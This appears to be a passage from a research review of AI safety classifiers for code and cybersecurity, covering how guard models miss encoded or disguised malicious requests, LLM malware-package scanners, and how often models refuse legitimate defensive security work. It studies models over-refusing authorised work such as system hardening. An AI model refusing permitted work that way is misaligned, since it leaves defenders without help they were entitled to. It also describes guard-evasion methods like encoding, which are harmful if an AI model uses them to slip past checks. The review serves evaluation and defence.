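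Other researchers separate malicious-code requests from insecure coding. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of malicious-code prompts, includes the 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks from an early Meta benchmark but excludes the benchmark's part on insecure coding.

A guard's low recall on insecure code may reflect the scope of its policy as well as its ability to read code. Kang and colleagues ran the guards with their default settings, so each applied its own policy rather than the rules behind the test. Llama Guard 3 covers hacking under non-violent crimes, according to *DIESEL* (2024), and a request for a function with an accidental flaw doesn't obviously belong there. Llama Guard 3 may have been right to pass most of these requests under its own policy.

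Detecting vulnerabilities would still be hard for a guard with a suitable policy. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested leading general models on a direct version of this task, deciding whether a function contains a vulnerability. Their false positive rates ran from 15% to 46%. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 64.7% of samples and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 60%. A specialised security model did better, with a false positive rate of 9.7% and an F1 of 0.873, but the best general model was close at 0.833. The tested models date from spring 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. The general models were told to look for vulnerabilities and tended to flag too much code, whereas guards without that instruction missed most vulnerabilities.

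The gap between the code and cyber scores is also hard to interpret, because the two sets of requests differ in both subject and wording. The attack and malware requests are in prose and openly ask for something malicious. The insecure-code requests describe a program, and the researchers removed every word that might reveal the flaw. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from the subject and how much from the missing warning words. A fairer comparison would include openly worded requests for flawed code, or attack requests without alarming words.

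The test with answers removes only part of this doubt. It gives the guard the flawed code itself, and recall rose for some guards, most of all for Bedrock Guardrail and Llama Guard 4, but fell for Llama Guard 3 8B, Granite Guardian 3B and LLM Guard. Because the flaws in this code are hidden weaknesses, the results are weak evidence of whether a guard would recognise working malware.

### How reliable are the labels?

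Language models wrote the test items, and each item's label comes from the instruction used to generate it. If a model was told to write a flawed function but wrote a sound one, the item is still labeled insecure. Synthetic requests may also differ from what people type. For example, the insecure-code descriptions had to name the function, its inputs and its outputs, which many programmers leave out.

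The labels on the harmless versions depend on a stated protective purpose, which an attacker could also claim. For example, the benchmark would label a request for a sample phishing email for a training course as safe, although the email would work just as well in a real attack. A provider with a stricter policy might want that request flagged, and would count some of Granite Guardian's false positives as correct decisions. The high false positive rates on phishing and vulnerabilities are therefore partly due to a disagreement about policy.

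*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) takes a different approach, offering 1,554 prompts with labels that several judges agreed on. It separates requests for working weapons from requests for security knowledge. This distinction is closer to the one a defender cares about because it depends on what the answer would contain, not on the user's stated reason.

Two of the researchers behind Poly-Guard work at Virtue AI, a company that sells AI security products. None of the 19 classifiers is the company's own.

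### Newer guard models

Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and the latest Nemotron and Granite guards appear to have no published scores on comparable code or cyber tests. The closest published test is in *Scam2Prompt* (2025), which tried an earlier Nemotron guard on generated code containing malicious links.

Newer guards score well above Llama Guard 4 on general safety tests. *TRACE* gives prompt F1 scores of 88.4 for the largest Qwen3Guard, 87.0 for gpt-oss-safeguard and 86.0 for a Nemotron guard, compared with 66.5 for Llama Guard 4. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety scores 0.86 on the prompts of Aegis 2.0, a general safety collection, and Llama Guard 4 scores 0.71.

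A newer guard model that scores better on social media content may not score better on code. Between Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 8B, the average F1 on Instagram content in Poly-Guard rose from 0.485 to 0.575, while the overall code score fell from 51.0 to 13.8.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists hacking as an example of a non-violent illegal act, next to drug production and stealing, and has no separate category for cyber misuse. The Qwen team did train the guard on matched pairs so that it would not react to single words, but the report's example pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", which are much easier to tell apart than an attacker's question about malware and a defender's.

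Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label might suit security work better. It marks texts whose harmfulness depends on context or on which reasonable policies differ, and whoever runs the guard can treat these texts as safe or unsafe. Many dual-use requests fit that description, and a company with a security team could choose the looser setting. The report's guard benchmarks cover chat safety and political topics but not code, so they don't show whether Qwen3Guard applies the label to the right requests.

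A single score would mean less for gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes it as a reasoning model trained to label content under whatever policy it is given. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so testers have to write one. An operator could remove the mismatch that affected Llama Guard 3 by adding a rule against insecure code, but the result would then depend on how well the operator wrote the rule.

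The models it derives from may lean towards over-flagging. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested the ordinary gpt-oss models as guards on 1,569 safe questions that sound unsafe. They had the highest false positive rates of the guards compared, although they had made the fewest errors on unsafe questions. The safe questions came from general collections such as XSTest, so the result may not carry over to security work.

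Anyone could settle much of this by running the newer guards on the public Poly-Guard data, after checking that the guards were not trained on it.

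## How often does disguised or indirect malicious code pass?

Published miss rates range from a few percent for the best malware scanners to nearly 100% for guard models that check code containing links to scam sites. The rates vary partly because they measure three different failures. An attacker may describe a malicious program as ordinary development work, such as part of an approved security test. A harmful program's text may look normal even though the web address it contacts belongs to a scammer. Or someone may encode a message or obfuscate a program (rewrite it so that its function is hard to read but its behaviour stays the same).

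### Requests that look like ordinary work

Researchers first studied requests for malicious code by measuring how often models refuse them. Among the earlier collections, RMCBench has 473 prompts that ask for malicious code directly. MalwareBench has 3,520 prompts built around jailbreaks, phrasings meant to get past a model's refusals.

Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, combined RMCBench and 320 of the MalwareBench prompts with six other collections into a set of 6,675 prompts. The set expands the 1,554-prompt bank from *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*. Five language models voted on whether each prompt asks for runnable software or only for information. The majority classified 4,748 prompts as requests for runnable malicious code and 1,923 as requests for harmful knowledge, with four left undecided. The labels seem stable because an earlier panel of five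 different models had judged 3,133 of the same prompts, and the two panels agreed on 94.45% of them.

An attacker who gets working ransomware can run it at once, while one who gets an explanation still has to write the program. A single refusal rate for both kinds of request hides this difference. It also makes collections of requests hard to compare, because the proportion of each kind varies so much.

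| Collection | Requests for runnable code | Requests for knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 1,993 | 2 |
| Scam2Prompt | 971 | 406 |
| CySecBench | 702 | 1,118 |
| RMCBench | 473 | 0 |
| MalwareBench (part) | 320 | 0 |
| RedCode | 160 | 0 |
| AdvBench | 123 | 393 |
| JailbreakBench (part) | 6 | 4 |

Suppose a model refuses 50% of requests for code and 90% of requests for knowledge. It would refuse 50% of RMCBench, 75% of CySecBench and about 80% of AdvBench. RMCBench's rate would be lowest because it has the largest share of requests for code, so the three figures alone wouldn't show that its disguises are the most effective.

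The 971 code requests from Scam2Prompt make up a fifth of the code set, but an honest developer might type them. A classifier that flagged all of them would score well on the combined set but annoy its users. Anyone using the set to test a classifier should therefore report results on those prompts separately.

Young and Moody's labelling produced a small accidental test of a content filter, though they did not measure how often classifiers pass these requests. One of their five judges, gpt-oss-120b, ran at a hosting provider whose filter blocked 123 of the prompts every time. Of these, 115 came from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests, mostly for information, and they made up 22.1% of that collection. The filter blocked only one of the 2,948 prompts in ASTRA, MalwareBench, RedCode and RMCBench, nearly all of which are requests for malicious code.

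The test is rough because each prompt was inside an instruction to classify it, and a filter could reasonably let a researcher classify prompts. But the AdvBench prompts were inside the same instruction, so the filter evidently reacted to something in them that requests for malicious code mostly lack. Disguise alone can't explain the difference, because ASTRA's prompts are framed as penetration tests, audits or security research, but RMCBench's are direct.

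### Code that looks harmless

In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token. The script sent the private key of the user's wallet to a scam site, and the user lost about $2,500. The request was innocent, and the site's address looked like that of a normal trading service.

*Scam2Prompt* measured how often models write such code. The researchers collected the text of known scam sites and had language models turn it into programming requests. They gave more than 265,000 of these requests to four production models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3. On average, 4.24% of the more than one million resulting programs contained a web address that at least one of three scam-detection services listed as malicious. Ordinary developers should see a lower rate, because every request in the test started from a scam site.

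The researchers next selected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to write malicious code. They checked by hand that each one read like a normal developer's request. Seven models from 2025 produced malicious programs for 12.9% to 47.3% of these requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, but its content filter stopped 40% of the requests. Of the programs it completed, 22.3% were malicious, close to GPT-5's 24.7%.

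Three moderation classifiers then checked the requests and the malicious programs from these seven models. The first was Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, which the researchers ran inside NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software.

| Classifier | Requests flagged | Malicious programs flagged | Flagged when shown both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 0 of 1,377 | 8 of 3,441 (0.2%) | – |
| OpenAI Moderation | 9 of 1,377 (0.7%) | 0 of 3,452 | 6 of 3,452 (0.2%) |
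| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88 of 1,377 (6.4%) | 291 of 3,452 (8.4%) | 517 of 3,452 (15.0%) |

(The published totals for the malicious programs differ slightly.)

The requests were meant to be innocent, so passing them was mostly right. The misses are in the other two columns. Nemotron's instructions already listed malware, and the researchers had added a category for the use of scam sites, so a gap in the policy cannot explain its result. The guard put all eight programs it caught under criminal planning instead.

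More likely, the guard could not identify which addresses were scams. A genuine payment service and a fake one can need almost identical code, so a classifier given only the program has little evidence to distinguish them. Llama Guard 3 did better when it was also given the request, perhaps because some requests named a suspicious service. *Scam2Prompt* gives no false positive rate for harmless programs, so even the 15% may partly reflect a tendency to flag cryptocurrency code.

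Looking up each address would show whether it is a known scam site. When the researchers let GPT-4o search the web and told it to check its links, the share of malicious programs it wrote for the 1,377 requests fell from 50.0% to 29.4%. Checking the addresses directly against the three detection services would have caught every malicious program in this test, but only because those services had supplied the labels. Such lists also miss new scam sites. The researchers reported newly found sites to one major list, and its maintainers confirmed and added 62 of them.

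### Encoded messages

*TRACE* tested 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts and on the output of four small reasoning models. The resulting 5,000 samples each contained a prompt, the model's step-by-step reasoning and its final answer. Some of the prompts used one of ten attack strategies. The most effective against the guards was encoding the request so that its harmful words no longer appeared.

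The table shows F1, out of 100, for the two guards that were best at judging reasoning overall. (PolyGuard is a guard model and has no connection with the Poly-Guard benchmark.)

| Guard model | Reasoning, all prompts | Reasoning, encoded prompts | Answers, all prompts | Answers, encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 84.26 | 38.85 | 86.11 | 35.16 |
| PolyGuard-8B | 82.57 | 15.25 | 84.15 | 29.89 |

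These figures concern encoded text, not obfuscated programs. An obfuscated program still has to run, so it keeps some of the structure of code, and a scanner can sometimes recover what it does.

The drop is also hard to convert into a miss rate, because F1 depends on the share of harmful items. If the four small models often failed to decode the prompts, they would have written harmful text less often, which alone would have lowered the scores. PolyGuard probably missed a lot, given the fall from 83 to 15, but confirming that would require its recall on the encoded prompts.

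### How good are scanners for malicious packages?

The best evidence on malicious programs comes from software registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, where developers download packages of code. Attackers upload packages that steal passwords or give them access to the developer's computer, and security companies now use language models to look for these packages. These scanners are prompted classifiers that are asked only about malware, so their results don't show how well a general guard such as Llama Guard would detect it.

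*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. The table shows seven of the tools, with false positive rates calculated from the published precision, recall and error counts.

| Tool | Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj (static mode) | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% |
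| IntelGuard | Language model that also sees similar known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| OSSGadget | Searches for suspicious text patterns | 91.6% | 79.3% |
| GuardDog | Rules that trace where data goes | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SAP (decision tree) | Machine learning on package statistics | 65.6% | 0.1% |
| Cerebro | Machine learning on sequences of behaviour | 58.8% | 0.4% |
| SocketAI | Language model that sees only the package | 44.4% | 0.7% |

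IntelGuard narrowly beat the best conventional tool, GuardDog, on both measures. SocketAI missed more than half of the malware. IntelGuard and SocketAI both used the language model GPT-4.1 mini, so the difference between them comes from how they use it. IntelGuard retrieves examples from a collection of more than 8,000 threat reports and has the model compare the package with them. SocketAI has the model critique its first verdict, which often reversed a correct detection, and reads at most 20 files per package.

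Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from its published description because its code is not public, so the original may perform differently. IntelGuard's threat reports may describe some of the attacks in the test, which would make new malware look easier to catch than it is.

Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, estimate that PyPI has about 73 harmless packages for every malicious one. At that ratio, with a false positive rate of 1.5%, fewer than half of IntelGuard's alarms would be right. The rate could be lower in practice, since Guo and colleagues deliberately chose popular packages, which tend to set off more alarms.

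Registry administrators need a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to interviews cited in *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (2026). PyPI introduced its own malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false positives. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector set to a false positive rate of 0.1% on 37 days of new PyPI uploads. It raised 81 false alarms, about two a day, but caught only 92 malicious packages, or 42.6% of the total.

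### What does obfuscation change?

Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80.3% of the malicious npm packages they examined, and they attribute this to the lack of mandatory scanning before publication. Overall detection rates are therefore a poor measure of how often detectors catch obfuscated malware.

Harmless packages use obfuscation too, often to protect a company's code from copying, so a scanner that treats it as proof of malice will raise false alarms. Ignoring obfuscation may cause the scanner to miss attacks hidden by it.

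Some conventional tools did much worse on obfuscated malware. SAP's decision tree and Cerebro caught 65.6% and 58.8% of all the malware, but each caught at most 26.6% of the packages with obfuscated text strings. Packj still caught 86.0% of them, which Guo and colleagues attribute to its focus on which functions a program calls. But Packj also flagged 85.5% of the harmless packages, so this is barely better than flagging packages at random.

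Undisguised malicious code can also be hard to detect. SAP's detection rate fell from 87.15% on malware from 2021 to 39.49% on malware from 2023. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to shorter, simpler malware that resembles ordinary packages, not to better obfuscation.

*Digital Camouflage* (2025) tested three chat models on the same functions before and after obfuscation by a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The title refers to malware, but the results section describes the task as finding vulnerabilities, so the results may apply more to flawed code than to malicious code.

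| Model | Recall before | Recall after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 85% | 80% | 25% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 80% | 40% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 90% | 40% | 70% |

(Four of the recall figures are calculations from the published accuracy and precision. They assume equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions.)

Obfuscation barely reduced recall for one model and raised it for the other two, while false alarms rose sharply for all three. It seems to have made the models flag code indiscriminately. The test may have been small, since the published rates are consistent with as few as 40 functions. All three models are now old.

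*CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wyss and colleagues in which language models consistently flagged an obfuscated program that only printed "Hello, World!". It also describes a harmless package that a model flagged only because it contained encoded code.

In their own test, the researchers ran GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash in two kinds of scanner on 512 unusually large npm files, 166 of them malicious, many with obfuscated code or large amounts of other people's code. The scanners missed 28.3% to 40.4% of the malicious files but had false positive rates of 0% to 1.2%. A large part of the problem was that most of the scanners could not process about 30% of the files, which were too long. The researchers counted these files as passed, as they would be in practice.

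CASHEWS is a program that decodes what it can and cuts irrelevant code before the model reads a file. When a file was still too long, the model received its most suspicious parts separately. With both steps, the scanners missed 15.7% to 22.3% of malicious samples, and false positive rates rose slightly, to between 0% and 2.9%. Before decoding, one model had labelled an obfuscated file "likely a legitimate commercial library". After decoding, it detected that the file sent licence credentials and system information to an outside address. Most of the researchers work at Socket, which sells a package scanner, so they have an interest in the result, but they do report the remaining misses.

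PyGuard, a scanner that combines a language model with behaviour patterns taken from earlier tools' mistakes, did much better. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that it was 99.50% accurate on ordinary PyPI packages and 98.28% accurate on 2,069 packages they had obfuscated themselves. Errors rose from about 1 in 200 packages to 1 in 58, a small change compared with the drops above.

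PyGuard's test was probably easier than real use. Attackers often publish the same code under many names, and the 8,543 malicious packages used to build PyGuard's patterns contained only 2,283 distinct pieces of malicious code. Some test packages are therefore likely to be near copies of those used to build the patterns. The obfuscated packages also all came from one public tool, while real attackers use many.

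The paper's comparison with older scanners also needs care. It reports 2 false positives for PyGuard and 1,927 to 2,117 for existing tools, but that range seems to describe the tools that raise more false alarms. On the larger set used to build the patterns, GuardDog wrongly flagged only 447 of about 9,600 harmless packages, while three other tools flagged between 7,699 and 8,422.

Language models find it easier to detect malware than to explain it. Ryan and colleagues tested 13 models with several styles of prompt. The models usually caught the malicious packages, but in 51% of the set-ups more than half of the alarms were false. This part of the test had only 10 malicious packages and 93 harmless ones, so each miss lowers recall by ten percentage points. In a second part, the researchers used 370 malicious packages and asked the models which suspicious features each one had. The models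 failed to report encoding-based obfuscation in 69.8% of the cases where it was present. They may still have recognised the package as malicious, but an analyst who relied on the explanation would often not learn that part of the code was hidden.

Models can recover some of what obfuscation hides. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) cites a test on scripts from one campaign of the Emotet malware family, in which the best model extracted 69.6% of the full web addresses and 88.8% of the domain names. These are useful leads for investigators, but the test did not measure whether models could tell malicious scripts from harmless ones.

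Decoding doesn't help if the harmful code is somewhere else. *MalTotal* (2026), another package scanner based on a language model, missed an attack because the code it read only started a second script, which did the damage. Running the program can reveal such an attack, but that means executing untrusted code.

Safety filters can also hinder this work. *JsDeObsBench* (2025) asked models to make obfuscated JavaScript malware readable, which is a routine step in analysing an attack. GPT-4o scored poorly because its safety filter rejected the requests.

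## How often do models refuse legitimate security work?

Published false refusal rates for security work range from under 1% to 100%. Current chat models answer almost every clearly harmless security question. They refuse more often when an attacker could also use the answer. Some coding agents refused every exercise in a set of harmless hacking tests. Most of these figures count only refusals that the model writes itself, but a few also include blocks by a separate classifier.

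### The first test of false refusals

Early tests of cyber safety measured only how often a model helped with attacks, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) added the false refusal rate, which is the percentage of harmless prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for prompts that carry a given risk.

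Bhatt and colleagues at Meta assembled 750 borderline prompts about cyber defence and related subjects. The prompts are harmless but may look malicious to a model. They give the example of scanning a network's ports (the numbered channels through which computers accept connections), which both administrators and intruders do.

Several models refused fewer than 15% of the borderline prompts, which were harmless, but CodeLlama-70B, a Meta model for programming, refused 70%. The older test could not reveal this problem because it used only attack requests. On that test, CodeLlama-70B refused nearly as many requests as the best models and looked like an improvement on earlier CodeLlama models, which had helped with many attacks.

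Models were generally refusing more often. Average compliance with the attack requests fell from 52% in the first round of tests, published in December 2023, to 28% in spring 2024, although the two rounds covered different models. Bhatt and colleagues also warn that closed systems such as GPT-4 may include extra safeguards, so some of the refusals they counted may have come from a filter instead of the model.

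Later tests copied the idea of scoring both errors. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* identifies it in MOCHA, a newer collection that pairs malicious requests with ordinary programming tasks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI tests models for its clients, and counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. It also says that people who ask for security help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. It gives no figures, and Scale sells such tests, but if it is right, even a low false refusal rate affects more people than correct refusals do.

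A version of CyberSecEval is one of five tests in the index that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced in December. The index scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. It deliberately starts with harms that have no legitimate use, so a model's ranking is a poor guide to how it handles dual-use security work.

### Short coding requests with security words

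The CyberSecEval prompts are long and ask for things that resemble attacks. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also refuse short, plainly harmless coding requests that contain a security word. They modelled their prompt set, XSCode, on XSTest and built it from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of 943 kinds of software and hardware flaw. A prompt of this kind might ask for a function that "injects" a logging tool into a program, a word that also refers to a family of attacks.

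A language model generated about 5,000 candidate prompts, and a second step removed any that were unnatural or expressed a preference about security. Six graduate students then picked 589 of the roughly 3,000 that remained.

The table gives the results for both sets of prompts, in percent. The researchers trained PurpCode-32B, their own model, to reason about security before it writes code.

| Model | CyberSecEval prompts answered | XSCode prompts answered with secure code |
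|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.1 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.0 | 87.6 |
| PurpCode-32B | 92.7 | 93.5 |
| o4-mini | 92.5 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.2 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.5 | 87.6 |

A model loses a point on XSCode if it refuses or if it answers with code that an automatic analyser flags as insecure, so the XSCode column is not a refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4 answered the most CyberSecEval prompts and had the lowest XSCode score, so it probably lost most of its points for insecure code. PurpCode-32B's lead on XSCode should also count for less, because Liu and colleagues used the same analyser to reward the model during training.

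The first column is closer to a refusal rate, although the language model that judged the answers also marked down irrelevant and unsafe ones. Five of the six models answered about 90% or more of the borderline prompts. Comparing them with the 2024 models is risky because Bhatt and colleagues detected refusals by matching phrases, a method Liu and colleagues considered less accurate. All six models also had a standing instruction that described safety rules, which may have made them more cautious than usual.

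*PurpCode* is more useful on how false refusals arise in training. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of teaching a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write secure code. The model answered 90.1% of the CyberSecEval prompts before this training and 26.3% after training with SafeCoder, an earlier method. SafeCoder raised the model's share of secure code on one test from 39.6% to 97.9%. The researchers' own method raised it to 98.4%, and the model then answered 97.9% of the CyberSecEval prompts. SafeCoder also damaged the model's ordinary programming, so some of its unanswered prompts may have received a useless reply rather than a refusal.

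Training rewards can accidentally encourage refusals. In an early version of PurpCode's training, the model earned a full reward for any response without insecure code, so it learned to earn it by writing no code. Liu and colleagues then gave the full reward only to responses that contained secure code, and a reward of 0.8 to refusals. They also added basic security questions on which a refusal earned nothing.

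### Requests from a student defence competition

CyberSecEval and XSCode use prompts made for testing, but Campbell and colleagues used requests from real defenders. Their data come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised all of this work, so the researchers count every refusal as an error.

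The set has 2,390 conversations, each with one request and one answer. The answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024. The models refused 291 times.

| Group | Refused |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| Request contains an offensive term | 30.5% |
| No offensive term | 11.2% |
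| Request states some authorisation | 21.8% |
| No stated authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The offensive terms are eleven words that both attackers and defenders use, such as "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "dump". System hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack, has the highest rate in the table even though it is among the most defensive kinds of security work.

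Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models respond to how closely a request resembles an attack, without accounting for its purpose. They suggest that claiming authorisation may make a refusal more likely, either because the claim marks the request as sensitive or because attackers often make it too. They also worry about automated defence, because an agent working alone may leave a server unprotected after a refusal, whereas a student can rephrase the request.

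These findings are serious if they hold. The overall rate looks fairly well supported, but several of the comparisons between groups rest on much less evidence than a reader would assume from the percentages.

### Were the refusals real?

The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list. Some of the phrases are clear refusals, such as "I can't help", but others are only warnings, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful reply about a suspicious file could easily contain "potentially malicious". Counting such replies as refusals would inflate the refusal rates most for malware analysis and for requests with offensive terms, two of the study's main results.

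Three of the researchers checked the method by reading 200 answers. The phrase search flagged 100 (50%) as refusals, the readers flagged 70 (35%), and the two disagreed on 40 (20%). The search must therefore have missed 5 real refusals and wrongly flagged 35 answers, about a third of all those it flagged.

The published rates are not necessarily upper bounds, although Campbell and colleagues describe them that way, because the search also missed refusals and most of the 2,390 answers were unflagged. The sample must have contained a larger share of flagged answers than the full set, where only 12.2% were flagged. If it was otherwise typical, about 65% of the 291 flagged answers were real refusals (189), and about 5% of the 2,099 others were refusals that the search missed (105). The total is 294, almost exactly the published number. However, five misses in 100 is a rough estimate, and the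 true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 18%.

So the errors may roughly cancel in the overall rate without cancelling within each group. The study does not give error rates for malware analysis or any other individual task.

The assumption that every refusal was false is also questionable. One refused request asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train competitors. The student had a legitimate reason, but an intruder could use the same program just as effectively. A refusal based only on this text could be justified, even though it failed a legitimate user.

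### How large were the groups?

Campbell and colleagues report refusal rates for each group but not the number of requests behind them, so the counts below are inferences from those rates.

The 2,390 must be the total number of answers from all three models, about 800 from each. The average of the three models' refusal rates is 12.1%, which nearly matches the overall rate. If each model had answered 2,390 requests, there would be 7,170 answers, and 291 refusals would be only 4% of them. If every request went to all three models, there were only about 800 different requests.

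Next, let *p* be the share of requests with an offensive term. The two groups together have to produce the overall rate of 12.18%:

30.5 × p + 11.2 × (1 − p) = 12.18

This gives *p* = 0.98 / 19.3, or about 5%. The whole numbers that fit best are 36 refusals among 118 requests with an offensive term and 255 among the other 2,272. A standard significance test on these counts gives a statistic of 37.2, and the study reports 37.3, so the counts are probably very close to the real ones.

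The models refused requests containing any of the eleven offensive terms far more often than other requests, and 118 requests with such a term are enough to rule out chance. But 255 of the 291 refusals, about 88%, were of requests with none of these terms, so attack vocabulary can explain only a small part of what the models refused.

The same method applies to the most striking number in the study. When a request had both an offensive term and a statement of authorisation, the models refused 50.0% of the time, compared with 28.7% for an offensive term alone. Let *q* be the share of the 118 requests that also stated an authorisation:

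50.0 × q + 28.7 × (1 − q) = 30.5

*q* is 1.8 / 21.3, or about 8.5%, which is ten requests. The 50% is therefore five refusals out of ten, and if the three models received the same requests, those ten may come from as few as four distinct requests. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 24% to 76%. That range includes 28.7%, so the data cannot show that authorisation made any difference to requests with offensive terms.

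The rates for individual tasks may have the same weakness. The 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening could come from 70 refusals in 160 requests or from 7 in 16.

### Does stating an authorisation backfire?

The broader comparison, 21.8% against 11.6%, rests on more data. The rates imply that between about 125 and 145 requests included a statement of authorisation. The difference is statistically significant, but its meaning is less clear because the two groups contain different requests. A student has more reason to mention permission when asking for a password-testing tool than when asking about a log file. Models may have refused authorised requests more often simply because those requests were riskier.

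The category is also broad. It includes "our network", "our system" and "competition" as well as phrases like "blue team" (the defending side) and "authorized", so many of these requests may not have claimed permission at all.

Campbell and colleagues tried to separate the effect of stating authorisation from the effect of the task itself. They had a language model remove signs of authorisation from the requests while keeping the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison of groups, but the drop amounts to only ten to twelve refusals.

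Some of that drop could have happened without the rewording. The researchers describe rewriting requests that a model had refused, but models often answer differently when they receive the same request twice. Some of the refusals may have been due to chance, and sending the original requests again would have shown how many turned into answers with the wording unchanged.

The safest reading is that an unverified statement of permission did not help these three models recognise legitimate work, and may have hindered them. These findings do not apply to authorisation that a provider has checked, which reaches the system by a different route.

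### What predicted a refusal?

Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a request whether a model would refuse it. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A classifier given only whether a request contained offensive terms or a statement of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 0.827. Refused requests also tended to be close to each other in meaning. Of the ten nearest neighbours of a refused request, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% of those of an answered request. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had learned to refuse any request close enough in meaning to harmful content, instead of reacting to single words.

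The low score for keywords is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Only about 5% of requests contained an offensive term, so no classifier could predict refusals well from those terms alone. On the reconstructed counts, they would give an AUC of about 0.54, even though their presence nearly tripled the refusal rate.

Duplicate requests may have inflated the high score for embeddings. If each request went to all three models, nearly every request appears in the data three times. Unless the researchers kept all copies of a request in the same split, the classifier could have trained on one copy and been tested on another, and a request's nearest neighbours would include its own duplicates. The embeddings may also have captured topics where helpful answers tend to include a phrase like "potentially malicious". Still, the finding that refusals depend on more than a few keywords is convincing,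 because most of the refused requests contained none of them.

### Newer models on questions from a public site

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, tested eight newer models on 150 real questions from Security StackExchange, a public question-and-answer site. They call the test 3R-Bench. They narrowed 66,443 records to 300 candidates, had three security experts review each one, and kept only the questions on which all three agreed.

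The final set has 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk questions. Benign questions have a clear defensive, educational, administrative or authorised purpose. Ambiguous ones involve dual-use abilities or leave out who gave permission. High-risk ones ask for something that could directly enable harm, such as unauthorised access.

Yang and colleagues sorted outcomes into four kinds: the model refuses, gives partial help that leaves out the operational core, complies in full, or gives no answer because the provider blocked the request. The eight models produced these results on the ambiguous questions.

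| Model | Refusal | Partial help | Full help | Provider block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 3 | 47 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 3 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 21 | 25 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 16 | 33 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 8 | 9 | 33 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 12 | 38 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0 | 2 | 48 | 0 |
| All (400 answers) | 9 | 76 | 301 | 14 |

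Models gave full help in 75.3% of cases and refused outright in only 2.3%. Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.6 Sol refused any questions outright, but Opus gave full help on 47 and Sol on 30, a difference that would be missed by counting refusals alone.

The remaining quarter is not a false refusal rate, because the experts chose these questions as ones where partial help or even a refusal would be reasonable. The benign questions are a better test. In a panel of 25 benign questions put to all eight models, the models answered 199 of 200 in full. They were not simply answering everything, since they complied with only 102 of 200 high-risk requests in the same panel.

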